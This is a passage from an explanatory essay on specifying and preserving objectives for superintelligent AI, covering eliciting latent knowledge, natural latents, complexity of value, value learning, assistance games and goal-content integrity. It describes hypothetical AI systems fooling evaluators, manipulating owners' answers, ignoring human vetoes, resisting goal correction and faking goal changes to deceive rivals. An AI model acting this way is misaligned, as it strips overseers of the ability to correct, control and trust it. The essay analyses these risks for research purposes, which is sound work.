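Instead of writing such a specification, designers might train a machine to answer questions about its model in human terms. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, examine this idea using the SmartVault, a hypothetical automated building that protects a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the security camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. The system then picks a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these sequences might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor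 must somehow represent the tampering. The designers therefore add a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

The designers want the reporter to be a "direct translator". Suppose people think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country, while the predictor records what is at each point in space. A direct translator finds the points that the diamond occupies and reports whether they are in the vault, in the bag or abroad. But training might produce a "human simulator", which predicts what a person would conclude from the video. Both give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened, and people can supply reliable training answers only in those cases. Their answers differ when the video shows a perfect fake. A diamond or paperclip maximiser that relied on a human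 simulator would again have a reason to fool the camera.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned this worry into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If the evaluator makes mistakes in its feedback during training, and an agent can learn the pattern of those mistakes, the best-performing agent is one that copies the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, the honest agent and the copying agent score equally well. A training method that judges agents only by their behaviour then has no basis for preferring the honest one, so it cannot guarantee honesty.

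The second theorem does not establish how often training would go wrong, and it does not rule out methods that examine an agent's internal workings. It also understates the difficulty in one respect, because Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables, which sets ontological crises aside. They ask what it would mean for an agent to answer honestly about a variable that has no counterpart in its own model. ARC, the research centre that published the SmartVault story, regards learning to map between an AI's model and a human's as the core of the problem.

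Some evidence suggests that current language models represent facts that they do not report. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which a linear probe, a simple formula applied to a model's internal activity, recovered the correct answers from "quirky" models that gave wrong ones. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites similar work as evidence that the gap between a direct translator and a human simulator is more than a theoretical possibility. However, researchers could check these probes because they already knew the answers. They could not check a superintelligence in the same way on questions that people cannot answer.

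### Concepts that different minds might share

Translation would be easier if very different minds tended to form the same concepts. In AXRP's podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, hypothesises that many kinds of minds will converge on roughly the same concepts, and that people mostly use these concepts too. Under this hypothesis, the concepts summarise the information about a thing that still matters at a distance. For example, a water bottle contains an enormous number of molecules, but six numbers give its position and orientation. Wentworth also points out that babies learn the word "apple" from one or two examples, whereas a learner with no prior idea of which groupings were likely would need something like 2^1,000,000 labelled pictures.

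Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved a theorem about when one agent's concept is certain to have a counterpart in another's model. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them differently. A latent variable is something that a model uses to explain observations without being an observation itself. Alice's variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

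- Mediation: once Alice knows the variable, learning about one part of the world tells her nothing more about the other.
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out the variable.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. Measuring either of two well-separated regions of the gas gives a good estimate of the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the exact state of one region reveals almost nothing about the other. The theorem then implies that any variable Bob uses to explain fully what the two regions have in common must also determine the temperature, because the temperature is one of the things they have in common.

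Natural latents are also the only variables with this guarantee. Bob could use the complete state of either region as his variable. If Alice's variable must be recoverable in both cases, each region alone must determine it, which is the redundancy condition.

This partly solves the problem in de Blanc's example of the agent that controls temperature. If the agent's quantum model makes the same predictions about the gas as its classical one, and fully explains how the regions are related, it must contain something equivalent to temperature. But natural latents do not always exist, and the useful ones are usually approximate. Diamond looks like a good candidate, because almost any fragment of a stone reveals its crystal structure. The theorem also shows only that a translation exists, so someone still has to find which part of the new model corresponds to the word "temperature".

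Researchers have also compared the concepts of existing models with those of people. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study by Du and colleagues in which people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 judged which of several objects was the odd one out. The study collected 4.7 million of these judgments, covering 1,854 objects. For each group, the researchers found 66 dimensions that accounted for the choices. Many of the models' dimensions were easy to interpret, such as whether something was related to animals, and they corresponded closely to the human ones.

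The later paper *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) used ratings of meaning to explain how closely the brain activity of speakers and listeners matched. Ratings from language models explained the match about as well overall as ratings from people, but different aspects of meaning were responsible. Predicting brain activity well is therefore weak evidence that a model organises its concepts as people do.

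For a superintelligence, the trend in agreement between artificial models and human brains matters more than the present level. *The Platonic Brain* (2026), a study of models trained on electrical recordings from the brain, discusses the prediction that artificial models will come to resemble human brains more closely as they become more capable. It argues that before researchers interpret a closer match as convergence, they must find out whether independently trained models of the recordings become more alike as they improve. Even strong convergence on everyday objects would not show how a model classifies things that no person has ever seen.

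### Whether borderline cases have a true answer

A diamond maximiser that learns about neutrons will find that some carbon atoms, called carbon-14, have two more neutrons than the common kind. They form the same chemical bonds but are heavier. Arbital compares asking whether they count as carbon to asking whether chimpanzees count as persons. People can agree on all the facts about chimpanzees' brains and still disagree about how much to care about chimpanzees. On this view, rewriting a goal in the terms of a new model can require a value judgment that the old goal doesn't determine.

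Wentworth is less concerned with exact boundaries. In the AXRP interview, he compares concepts to clusters of similar things, which can have a definite centre and spread without a sharp edge. Whales resemble fish in body shape but belong with mammals by ancestry, so the more useful grouping depends on what one wants to know. Two minds could therefore share the concept of a fish even if they disagreed about whether some animals are fish.

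Some agents can ignore borderline cases. A machine that guards a diamond can choose a plan that leaves the stone whole and in the vault, without deciding whether diamond dust would count. Christiano and colleagues likewise concentrate on questions whose meaning is clear to people. A maximiser has more trouble ignoring borderline cases, because they may be the most efficient way to raise its score. Making a paperclip a hundred times smaller in every dimension uses a millionth of the steel, so the same supply yields a million times as many. A machine that counts paperclips therefore has a strong reason to make the smallest objects that qualify, and nearly all of them might be too small to hold paper. A minimum length would prevent this, but the machine could still save steel by using the thinnest wire the definition allowed.

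Borderline cases make it harder for designers to get the paperclips they had in mind, but they do not show that a paperclip maximiser is impossible. Any definite rule for settling them, however arbitrary, would still give the machine a simple objective to maximise. The machine could ask its programmers about each doubtful case, but Arbital points out that it would first have to identify the programmers in its new model. If its definition of a programmer treated carbon atoms as basic objects, then after discovering quantum fields it could find nobody who fits the definition.

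## Short objectives and objectives the agent has to learn

Even if the machine's model of the world is complete and contains every concept that people use, its designers still have to specify its objective, and "as many paperclips as possible" leaves open what counts as a paperclip. In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), the philosopher Steve Petersen lists some unclear cases. Staples and C-clamps might count because they hold things together. A clip 20 nanometres long couldn't hold any paper, and a very flimsy one would snap when used, but both have the right shape. The machine could also run a computer simulation of clips with the same structure as real ones. Or it might make ordinary steel clips that nobody could ever use, because it had already turned all the paper and people into clips. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, the machine has to leave some people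 and paper alone, which makes it much less dangerous.

If the designers showed the machine a sample clip and told it to make more things like that, they would still have to say which similarities matter, since a clip can resemble the sample in its size, its history or the dust on its surface. Petersen concludes that any even slightly abstract goal involves too many details to program in advance.

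This claim seems too strong for paperclips. Answering yes or no to each of the six doubtful cases above gives 2^6 = 64 possible goals, but recording the answers takes only six bits. More questions would come up, but arbitrary rules could settle most of them, as Petersen concedes at the end of his paper. Someone might specify a clip by its alloy, shape and size, each within a stated tolerance, and a superintelligence might then maximise the number of such clips. That objective might fill a page instead of a sentence, but it would still be short.

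A designer can't answer such questions arbitrarily when a short objective is supposed to capture what people want, because the answers then matter a great deal.

### Simple formulas for human values

Yudkowsky often met people who thought they had found a short utility function that would make a superintelligence do everything right. One proposal he discusses in *Fake Utility Functions* (2007) is to maximise complexity. When he asks what would happen to a mother's love for her children, a supporter answers that the machine would encourage it because the relationship between parent and child is complex. Yudkowsky replies that the machine would look for anything more complex, and if it found something, it would have no reason to devote resources to families.

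He also thinks this supporter has the argument backwards. Someone who valued only complexity would say that a mother's love is good because it makes the world more complex, and would stop valuing that love if it became simpler. A supporter who recommends complexity because it leads to love evidently values love already. The same argument applies to any single principle that people defend by its pleasant consequences.

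Yudkowsky thinks people have many separate values, and that parents do not derive their love for a child from any other value. A commenter on the essay was more sympathetic to simple principles, and often found that when a compressed statement of their morality conflicted with their actual opinions, the opinions needed correcting. Many utilitarians reason similarly. If they are right, the best objective could be simpler than people's present opinions, though someone would still have to define happiness or whatever else the objective mentioned.

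Arbital's *Complexity of value* begins with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. The entry claims that such values contain many independent facts, that no short principle generates them all, and that leaving out a small part can destroy most of what people care about.

The second claim rests partly on a counting argument. There are 2^80 times as many possible 1,000-byte files as 990-byte files, so almost none of the longer files can have a 990-byte description. But human values are not a file picked at random, and many files that people use compress very well. The entry says it cannot show that every proposed simplification must fail, but it cites past failures, such as Bentham's attempt to reduce all value to pleasure.

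A short description of human values may exist. The Arbital entry describes a hypothetical tiny program that reruns evolution until it produces a species much like ours, then uses that species to identify what is valuable. Running the program would take an absurd amount of computing power, and it would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species. The entry therefore limits its claim to descriptions that people could reliably find and acceptably use.

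The entry illustrates the third claim with a case in which 1,000 bytes describe a worthwhile life exactly, but the designers supply only 950. The machine might then achieve none of the value instead of 95% of it, for example if the missing bytes required somebody to be conscious. Leaving out adventure would presumably lose much less of the value. But the loss can be large even when the omission sounds modest. Yudkowsky mentions Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" as a picture of a world where machines provide for people but leave them no control over their own lives.

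### How a powerful search satisfies the wording

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines an Outcome Pump, a mindless device that keeps resetting time until a specified result occurs. Its owner uses a wheelchair and has an elderly mother trapped in a burning building. The device does not understand English, so the owner gives it a measurable goal, which is to get the mother as far as possible from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the owner forbids explosions, she falls from an upstairs window and breaks her neck.

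"Get my mother out of the building" sounds like a safe request because a human rescuer would never consider most of the ways to fulfil it. The owner of a wish-granting device could keep adding exceptions, but each one would cover only a few of the possible outcomes. The owner also cares whether the mother is burned or traumatised, and whether the family dog dies in the rescue. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". That conclusion depends on how much the device can do. A stairlift is fairly safe with a very short objective because it can only go up and down.

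A more powerful search is more likely to choose a plan that fits the wording of an objective but defeats its purpose. Suppose that one plan in 10,000 is like this, and that these plans score higher than all the others. A search that tries 100 plans at random has about a 1% chance of choosing one of them, while a search that tries 100,000 has about a 99.995% chance. An objective can therefore work well while a system is weak and fail once the system becomes more capable.

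*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) applies similar reasoning to moral theories. A machine that maximised pleasure might fill the universe with the smallest possible minds, each repeating one extremely pleasant experience. A machine that minimised human suffering might painlessly kill everyone. A machine that maximised the satisfaction of human desires might rewire people to want nothing except to lie on the ground. This could be easier than satisfying their present desires, which are inconsistent and often conflict with those of others.

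These outcomes are guesses, and Muehlhauser and Helm say nobody can predict exactly what such a machine would do. But most people would reject a world of tiny contented minds even if it contained as much pleasure as possible, which suggests that they also value things other than pleasure.

### Whether the machine would know what people meant

Many people find these stories implausible, because a superintelligence would surely know that nobody wanted this. Bill Hibbard used this argument to defend one of his own proposals. *Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) quotes his 2001 suggestion that simple machines could learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and that designers could then build what they learned into more intelligent machines as basic values. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard answered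 that a machine clever enough to control the galaxy could tell a smiley face from a human face.

Richard Loosemore takes Hibbard's side in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. His main example is a machine that is supposed to make people happy and decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip, even though its programmers protest that they didn't mean that. Loosemore argues that a superintelligence would know that its concepts are imprecise, that it often has to cut its reasoning short, and that its design may contain errors. If it still refused to question its conclusion, it would be acting as if it were infallible while knowing that it was not. He concludes that a machine with this contradiction in its design would have made similar blunders throughout its development, so it could never have become superintelligent.

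One commenter replied with a case in which programmers try to define benevolence, but their code picks out a different property, which the commenter gave the neutral name B001. What people mean by benevolence is B002. The machine can understand this and still have no reason to pursue B002, because its code ranks plans by B001. Loosemore answered that this only repeats the standard story he was trying to refute in his essay.

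However, the reply seems to remove the contradiction. The machine can doubt its conclusion that the drip maximises B001 and check its reasoning thoroughly. The programmers' protest is evidence that they did not want B001, but not that some other plan would produce more of it.

Loosemore is more convincing about what designers could do. They could add code that compares each plan with what the programmers now say they intended, and give this check priority over efficiency. Yudkowsky thinks checking is a good idea, but worries that a machine whose goal is to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains to make them approve. Loosemore asks why the machine would not have to check with them first. The answer depends on what the designers write. A rule against acting without prior approval forbids the rewiring, but if the machine's goal is to get as much approval as possible, rewiring may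 be the best way to achieve it.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more recent objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He sees how objectives could go badly wrong if designers had to code them as simple formulas, but denies that we can assume a superintelligence would need to receive its goals this way. He tested a story by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a machine trying to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours to test drugs. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would infect everyone, it answered that it would not, because its goal would be to save lives and not to cause unnecessary harm.

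This is some evidence that capable systems need not interpret their instructions extremely literally, which makes one kind of accident less likely. It is weaker evidence about what would guide such a system's plans. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing might give the same answer in a conversation whether or not it would act accordingly. If GPT-4o does act on a sensible interpretation, this is because its developers' training produced that behaviour. The example gives no reason to think that a system built to pursue a different goal would abandon it on learning what people had meant.

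Matthew Barnett argues in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that GPT-4 was already good at working out people's preferences from human data, and so specifying human values has proved easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues had suggested. In 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, denying that he had ever expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting human values. He wrote that the essay was about how much information a machine's own preferences would have to contain. Barnett agrees that understanding human values is different from caring about them, so part of their dispute is about what people had claimed.

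Barnett's observation still matters for simple objectives, because if a system already contains a good model of human values, its objective might be little more than an instruction to follow that model. A commenter on *Fake Utility Functions* made a similar point about a genie whose only final goal is to interpret instructions correctly. Understanding language is extremely complex, but a machine that already understands it needs little more to have this goal. Another commenter replied that the machine also has to be motivated by what it understands. Even with the right motivation, a powerful search might find plans that the model wrongly rates highly, just as the Outcome Pump found explosions.

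### Keeping several candidate objectives

Designers could instead leave the machine uncertain about its objective. In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that considers many possible utility functions and gives each a probability of being the right one. *Value learning*, an entry on LessWrong, compares this agent to AIXI, which weighs many hypotheses about its environment in a similar way. In a simplified form of Dewey's rule, the agent chooses the action a with the highest value of:

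Σ P(U | evidence) × U(a)

The sum runs over every candidate utility function U, and U(a) stands for the expected utility of action a under U.

Suppose an agent gives U₁ a weight of 0.7 and U₂ a weight of 0.3. A bold action is worth 10 under U₁ but −100 under U₂, while a cautious action is worth 4 under both. The bold action scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−100) = −23, and the cautious one scores 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 4 = 4. The agent therefore takes the cautious action, even though U₁ is probably right and scores the bold action higher. It would take the bold action only if its weight for U₁ rose above about 0.945.

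The agent can do better by asking which function is right. If the answer is reliable, the agent has a 0.7 chance of taking the bold action for 10 and a 0.3 chance of settling for 4. Its expected score is then 8.2, so it should ask if doing so lowers its score by less than 4.2. A paperclip maximiser might ask people where to find steel, but it would have no reason to ask whether it should make paperclips.

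Dewey's rule also requires the designers to find some way to set a common scale for all the candidate utility functions. The unit of a utility function is arbitrary, so dividing all of U₂'s values by 100 does not change which outcomes it favours. But the bold action would then score 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−1) = 6.7 and the cautious one about 2.8, so the agent would choose the bold action.

The agent must also judge its plans by the weights it will later give to its possible utility functions. *Value learners and wireheading*, a LessWrong post, gives the example of a drone delivering a sandwich to a customer who may be at home or at work. Suppose both places are equally likely and a correct delivery is worth 1. If the drone averages the two utility functions using its present weights, each destination scores 0.5 whatever it discovers, so it has no reason to accept even a small loss of utility to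 find the customer. If it instead uses the weights it will have after finding the customer, it expects a score of 1, minus the utility lost in searching.

Judging plans by future weights can give the agent an incentive to influence those weights. In the earlier example, suppose the owner's answer determines which function is right, and the agent can persuade the owner to choose U₁. It can then take the bold action and score 10, more than the 8.2 it would expect from asking honestly. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) works out when certain agents have this problem and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

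Dewey's rule also avoids it if the weights are proper probabilities. If the agent has pushed its owner into giving an answer, that answer is weak evidence of what the owner really wanted, so the weights should hardly change. The danger comes from treating the answer as the definition of the right function instead of as evidence about it. A useful test from *Value learners and wireheading* is whether the agent would press a magic button that rewrote people's brains. If pressing it would raise the agent's expected utility, the design is flawed.

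### Assistance games

Stuart Russell has developed a version of this idea, called an assistance game, in which the evidence comes from human behaviour. A person and a machine receive the same score, which depends on the person's preferences, but only the person knows these at the start. The machine has to infer them from what the person does, including any instructions or corrections. It therefore has a reason to observe the person and ask questions, and the person has a reason to teach it.

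The machine can also have a reason to let the person stop it. Suppose it thinks a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the machine announces the plan and the person vetoes it whenever it is bad, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The machine does best by announcing its plan and accepting the person's decision.

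The main objection is that the machine defers to people only while it is uncertain. Suppose people make the wrong decision about such plans 5% of the time. The machine should still consult the person in the example above, because doing so is worth 5.3. But if it becomes 99% sure that the plan is good, acting at once is worth 9.7 and consulting the person only about 9.4. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

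If the machine is right about what the person wants, ignoring a mistaken veto is good for the person. But its confidence may come from a false assumption about how people's choices reflect their preferences. A machine that assumed people always choose what is best for them would conclude that someone who lost at chess had wanted to lose. It might also have left the person's real preferences out of its list of candidates, in which case more evidence could make it more confident in the wrong preferences. The machine would then be least willing to let people stop it when they most needed to.

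### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed a more ambitious target called coherent extrapolated volition. The machine would try to work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were. It would act where these improved wishes agreed. The proposal is meant to keep the machine from making today's moral mistakes permanent, which it might do if it learned only from present behaviour. Muehlhauser and Helm recommend a related family of theories, based on what people would prefer under ideal conditions.

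The main objection is that there may be no single answer for the machine to find. People who knew more might still disagree about how to weigh liberty against equality, or the interests of animals against those of humans. One person's wishes might also develop differently depending on which books they read first. The designers could tell the machine to average the results or take a vote, but then the outcome would depend on the designers' view of what is fair. If the machine acted only where everyone agreed, it might do very little.

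The description is also much less complete than it sounds. English speakers roughly understand what it means to be closer to the person one wishes to be, but a program would need a definite procedure for working this out. Arbital describes coherent extrapolated volition as a "meta" solution because it specifies how a machine should find its goal, not the goal itself. According to the entry, nobody knows a simple rule of this kind that would infer people's true values from observations of them.

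### Hume's dilemma

All these designs assume that a machine can learn a final goal, which Petersen finds puzzling. Instrumental goals are easy to learn because a machine can test whether they serve a further goal. Starting with only the rules of chess, the program AlphaZero soon learned to protect its queen, because keeping the queen usually helped it win. A final goal serves no further goal, so a machine can't test it this way. If a machine changes its final goal because the goal falls short of some standard, then meeting that standard looks like its real final goal. If there is no standard, the change is arbitrary and hardly counts as learning. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma, after the philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot change people's goals unless they already have some other goal in the background.

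Bostrom calls the standard in Dewey's design a value criterion, which determines what makes a candidate utility function the right one. He accepts that the agent's final goal stays the same and that learning "changes only the AI's beliefs about the goal" (quoted in Petersen 2020, *Machines learning values*). His example is a machine whose goal is to realise the values he has described in an envelope. The machine's guesses about these values improve as it learns more about Bostrom. In the meantime it has little reason to harm people, since doing so would probably go against what is in the envelope.

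Petersen is willing to call this learning. He compares the machine to Ebenezer Scrooge in *A Christmas Carol*. We could say that Scrooge replaces the goal of wealth with that of spreading good cheer, or that he wanted to be happy all along and finds out what happiness involves. On either description, he comes to understand a vague goal more precisely.

Petersen still needs a standard for judging which precise version of a vague goal is better, and he proposes overall coherence. He means that an agent's beliefs and goals should fit together as well as possible, and that it may revise any of them to improve the fit. This is different from satisfying the axioms of expected utility theory. For example, a machine whose goal both requires and forbids clips shorter than 20 nanometres has to give up one of these demands. If it learns that a certain material does not exist, it should stop trying to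 make clips from it. In 2016 Petersen thought this standard was too formal to count as a goal. By 2020 he was willing to say that maximal coherence was such an agent's true final goal, and that the agent could not learn or change it.

An agent cannot seek coherence alone, because it needs some beliefs and goals to fit together. Petersen suggests giving it several simple reward signals that would blend into one complex goal, much as hunger, tiredness and loneliness together might guide people towards something like a good life. He illustrates the blending with the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who had to choose between staying at Columbia University and moving to Harvard. Petersen imagines these scores:

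| University | Research | Comfort | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 |

If the three considerations count equally, Columbia wins by 20 to 19. If their weights are 5, 3 and 2, Harvard wins by 67 to 61. With weights of 3, 3 and 4, Columbia wins by 69 to 61. Each score is simple, but the scores do not determine a choice without weights or a rule for finding them. Using several simple objectives therefore leads to the same problem of the missing standard, unless coherence can settle the weights. Petersen admits that the exact nature of coherence still needs to be worked out.

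### A simple objective one level up

Formally, Dewey's agent still maximises a single fixed utility function. Let h be the complete history of what the agent does and observes. All its evidence is part of h, so the final weights depend only on h, and we can write:

V(h) = Σ P(U | h) × U(h)

V gives each history one number and does not change when the agent learns something. *Value learners and wireheading* makes this point about Dewey's equations by noting that a fixed rule for updating utility functions in response to the agent's history is just another utility function over histories.

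Bostrom's envelope goal is about as short as the paperclip goal, but it refers to an object that could contain hundreds of pages. A superintelligence could therefore have an objective with a short description and still care about friendship, freedom and everything else on Frankena's list, because the description would specify where to look. This works for an envelope because someone has already written down the contents. Nobody has done that for human values, so the designers would have to explain how to extract them from people's words, choices and brains. If that explanation were very long, the objective would not be simple.

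The value criterion also needs to be right from the start, because it determines how the machine interprets everything it learns. Suppose the criterion treats what people say they want when frightened as what they really want. Interviewing a million more frightened people would then make the machine more confident in its mistake. If the same people gave different answers when calm, the machine would have no reason to revise its conclusion.

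## Whether the agent would keep its objective

A superintelligence that could rewrite its own code could also rewrite its objective, but Omohundro and Bostrom expect that it usually wouldn't. A machine whose objective is to make paperclips would probably make fewer if that objective changed, so its current objective gives it a reason to prevent the change. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity. The argument is about whether a machine would keep a simple objective, and doesn't address whether it would acquire one.

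### Judging a new goal by the old one

Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers becoming a staple maximiser. It expects to make a million paperclips if it keeps its goal, and a million staples but only ten paperclips if it switches. It is still a paperclip maximiser when it decides, so it compares a million paperclips with ten and keeps its goal, even though a staple maximiser would approve of the switch.

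In Yudkowsky's illustration, someone offers Mahatma Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi does not want anyone to die and knows he would kill people if he took the pill, so he refuses it, even though his later self would be content. The argument applies whether or not the goal is good. A contented murderer would refuse a pill that turned him into Gandhi, and a machine with a pointless objective would protect it just as firmly.

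The argument covers only final goals. A paperclip maximiser would buy steel only as a means to make paperclips, so it would readily switch if it found a cheaper metal. Bostrom adds that such a machine might care more about preserving its goal than about preserving itself. Software can copy itself, so the machine could let its owners scrap it if a copy went on making paperclips.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that this reasoning holds for a superintelligence with desires picked at random, but only as a bias. Given several options, the agent is more likely than chance to choose one that preserves its desires, but the odds of that choice may still be less than even. In some cases, changing the goal is the best way to achieve it. Suppose an agent wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible, and pressing either button makes it want only to press the other. If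 the agent avoided the left button to preserve its current goal, it would never press that button at all.

### Three agents that can rewrite themselves

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into theorems. At each step, an agent in their model acts on the world and also chooses the utility function it will have at the next step. They compare three ways of evaluating that choice:

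- A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment.
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its present function, but overlooks how a new function would change its later actions.
- A realistic agent scores the future with its present function and predicts how a new function would change its later actions.

One example is a chess program that plays by typing moves into a text interface and gets a reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value. If ten games remain and each win is worth 1, the program would win six games if it kept trying to win and none if it replaced its utility function.

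| Agent | Score for keeping its goal | Score for changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal. The ignorant agent sees no difference between changing its goal and keeping it, so it might accidentally change it or damage its own circuits. The realistic agent keeps its goal but can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code.

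The proof for the realistic agent follows the reasoning about staples. Suppose a new version of the agent would act worse, by the present utility function, in some situation that might come next. Choosing that version has a lower expected utility than carrying on unchanged, so an agent that chooses optimally will not choose it. The same reasoning applies at every later step.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the good performance of realistic agents is nearly true by definition. In practice, the outcome depends on which kind of agent people build, and they warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, could produce the hedonistic kind. The theorem also doesn't rule out wireheading, so even a realistic chess program might reprogram the chessboard to report wins.

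A realistic agent has drawbacks for its designers too. If they gave it the wrong utility function, it would resist their attempts to correct it. If they planned to teach it human values by altering its utility function as evidence came in, it would try to prevent those changes. Dewey's value learner would not have this reason to resist learning, because its utility function stays fixed.

The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which of its actions will modify it, and that the world's response does not depend on the modification. The second assumption excludes cases where people or other machines inspect an agent's goal and treat the agent accordingly.

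### Whether giving up a goal is a mistake

Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. They say that being rational about means only requires an agent to take the necessary steps towards goals it has. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so the agent never has the goal while failing to pursue it.

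A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* gave the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue and needs two days to do it. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. Southan and colleagues' view implies that Marian can ignore the button without being irrational, since she paints on the first day and no longer wants a blue wall on the second. The critic thinks she makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall blue then and knows she has to press it to finish. Southan replies that an agent can foresee the failure and regard it as irrelevant, since it will not have the goal by then.

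For a paperclip maximiser, the critic seems right. If its utility is the number of paperclips ever made, any paperclips it fails to make next year lower the total, whatever it wants by then. Southan and colleagues' point applies to agents whose goals do not work this way, and intelligence alone does not guarantee that a superintelligence will care about the future only as a total of this kind. They argue that an AI could abandon its goals without being irrational, but they do not predict that it would.

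### Four reasons to change a final goal

Bostrom lists four kinds of situation in which an agent may deliberately change its own final goals. One is social signalling. A company might refuse to trade with a machine it expects to break its word, so the machine might adopt keeping its word as a final goal and let the company verify this. Another is social preferences. Other agents may care what the machine's goals are, and the machine may change them to please or frustrate those agents.

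An agent may also have preferences about its own goals. It might want to become motivated by compassion, much as someone might decide to have a child while expecting to love the child more than they can now imagine. A pure paperclip maximiser has no such preference, since it cares about its motives only as a means to more paperclips.

The last reason an agent might change its goal is that storing and processing the goal uses resources. Suppose a machine's utility function includes a huge appendix on how to value paperclips in extremely strong gravity. Keeping the appendix uses resources that could make 500 paperclips. The machine estimates a one-in-a-million chance that the appendix will ever affect a decision, in which case it would be worth 10 million paperclips. The appendix's expected value is ten paperclips, so the machine should delete it. A machine could also discard a part of its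 goal that applies only if a certain theorem is false, once it has proved the theorem.

An agent could therefore simplify a complicated objective to save memory. But saving memory would not be a reason to delete values that often affect its decisions, so a machine that cared about friendship and freedom as well as paperclips would not end up caring only about paperclips. A superintelligence is also likely to have plenty of memory, and a paperclip maximiser's objective is so short that there is little to delete.

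### Rivals who can see the objective

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, develop the social reasons at length. They give three conditions that are likely to cover most cases in which an advanced AI would want to change its utility function:

1. It expects to do better by its old utility function if it makes the change.
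2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Other agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

Miller and colleagues argue that the first condition can hold because other agents may respond to the goal itself. If they responded only to behaviour, a paperclip maximiser could presumably keep its goal and just behave in whatever way produced more paperclips. In one of their examples, a villain threatens to destroy everything you value unless you change what you want, and has a brain scanner that would detect whether you were pretending.

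They also describe a game in which a machine promises to reward Alice if she helps it. Suppose Alice owns a wire mill, and the machine's utility is the number of paperclips it makes. Once it has her wire, it can make 1,000 paperclips if it breaks its promise, but only 800 if it keeps it, because paying her would use up enough wire for 200. Alice can work out that the machine would break its promise, so she sends nothing and it makes only 100.

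Now suppose the machine visibly changes its utility function to the number of paperclips minus 500 for each promise it breaks. Breaking the promise is then worth 1,000 − 500 = 500, and keeping it is worth 800. Alice sees this and sends the wire. The machine pays her and makes 800 paperclips, so the change has gained it 700 by its old utility function.

The machine would do better still if it could fool Alice by pretending to change, because it could then take the wire and make 1,000 paperclips. If Alice would detect the pretence with probability d and then send nothing, faking yields an expected 1,000 × (1 − d) + 100 × d paperclips. This is more than 800 if d is below about 22%. The machine therefore has most reason to change its goal sincerely when others are good at checking. Miller and colleagues expect rivals to look for evidence that is hard to fake, and to worry that the machine has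 hidden a program that will later restore its old goal.

Some decision theories would let a machine keep a promise like this without changing its goal, if Alice could verify how it makes decisions. Miller and colleagues leave this possibility aside. If it works, the machine would have fewer reasons to alter its utility function, but a villain who scans for the goal itself would still give it one.

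Agreeing to change goals can also work against an agent's original goal. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance and adopt a shared goal that weights paperclips and thumbtacks equally. A stronger machine, whose goal favours thumbtacks and opposes paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree, because under their shared goal the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips. The paperclip maximiser has approved each step and ends up opposed to paperclips. It could have avoided this by making itself refuse any later change that was worse by its original goal, but its ally would then have had less reason to trust it.

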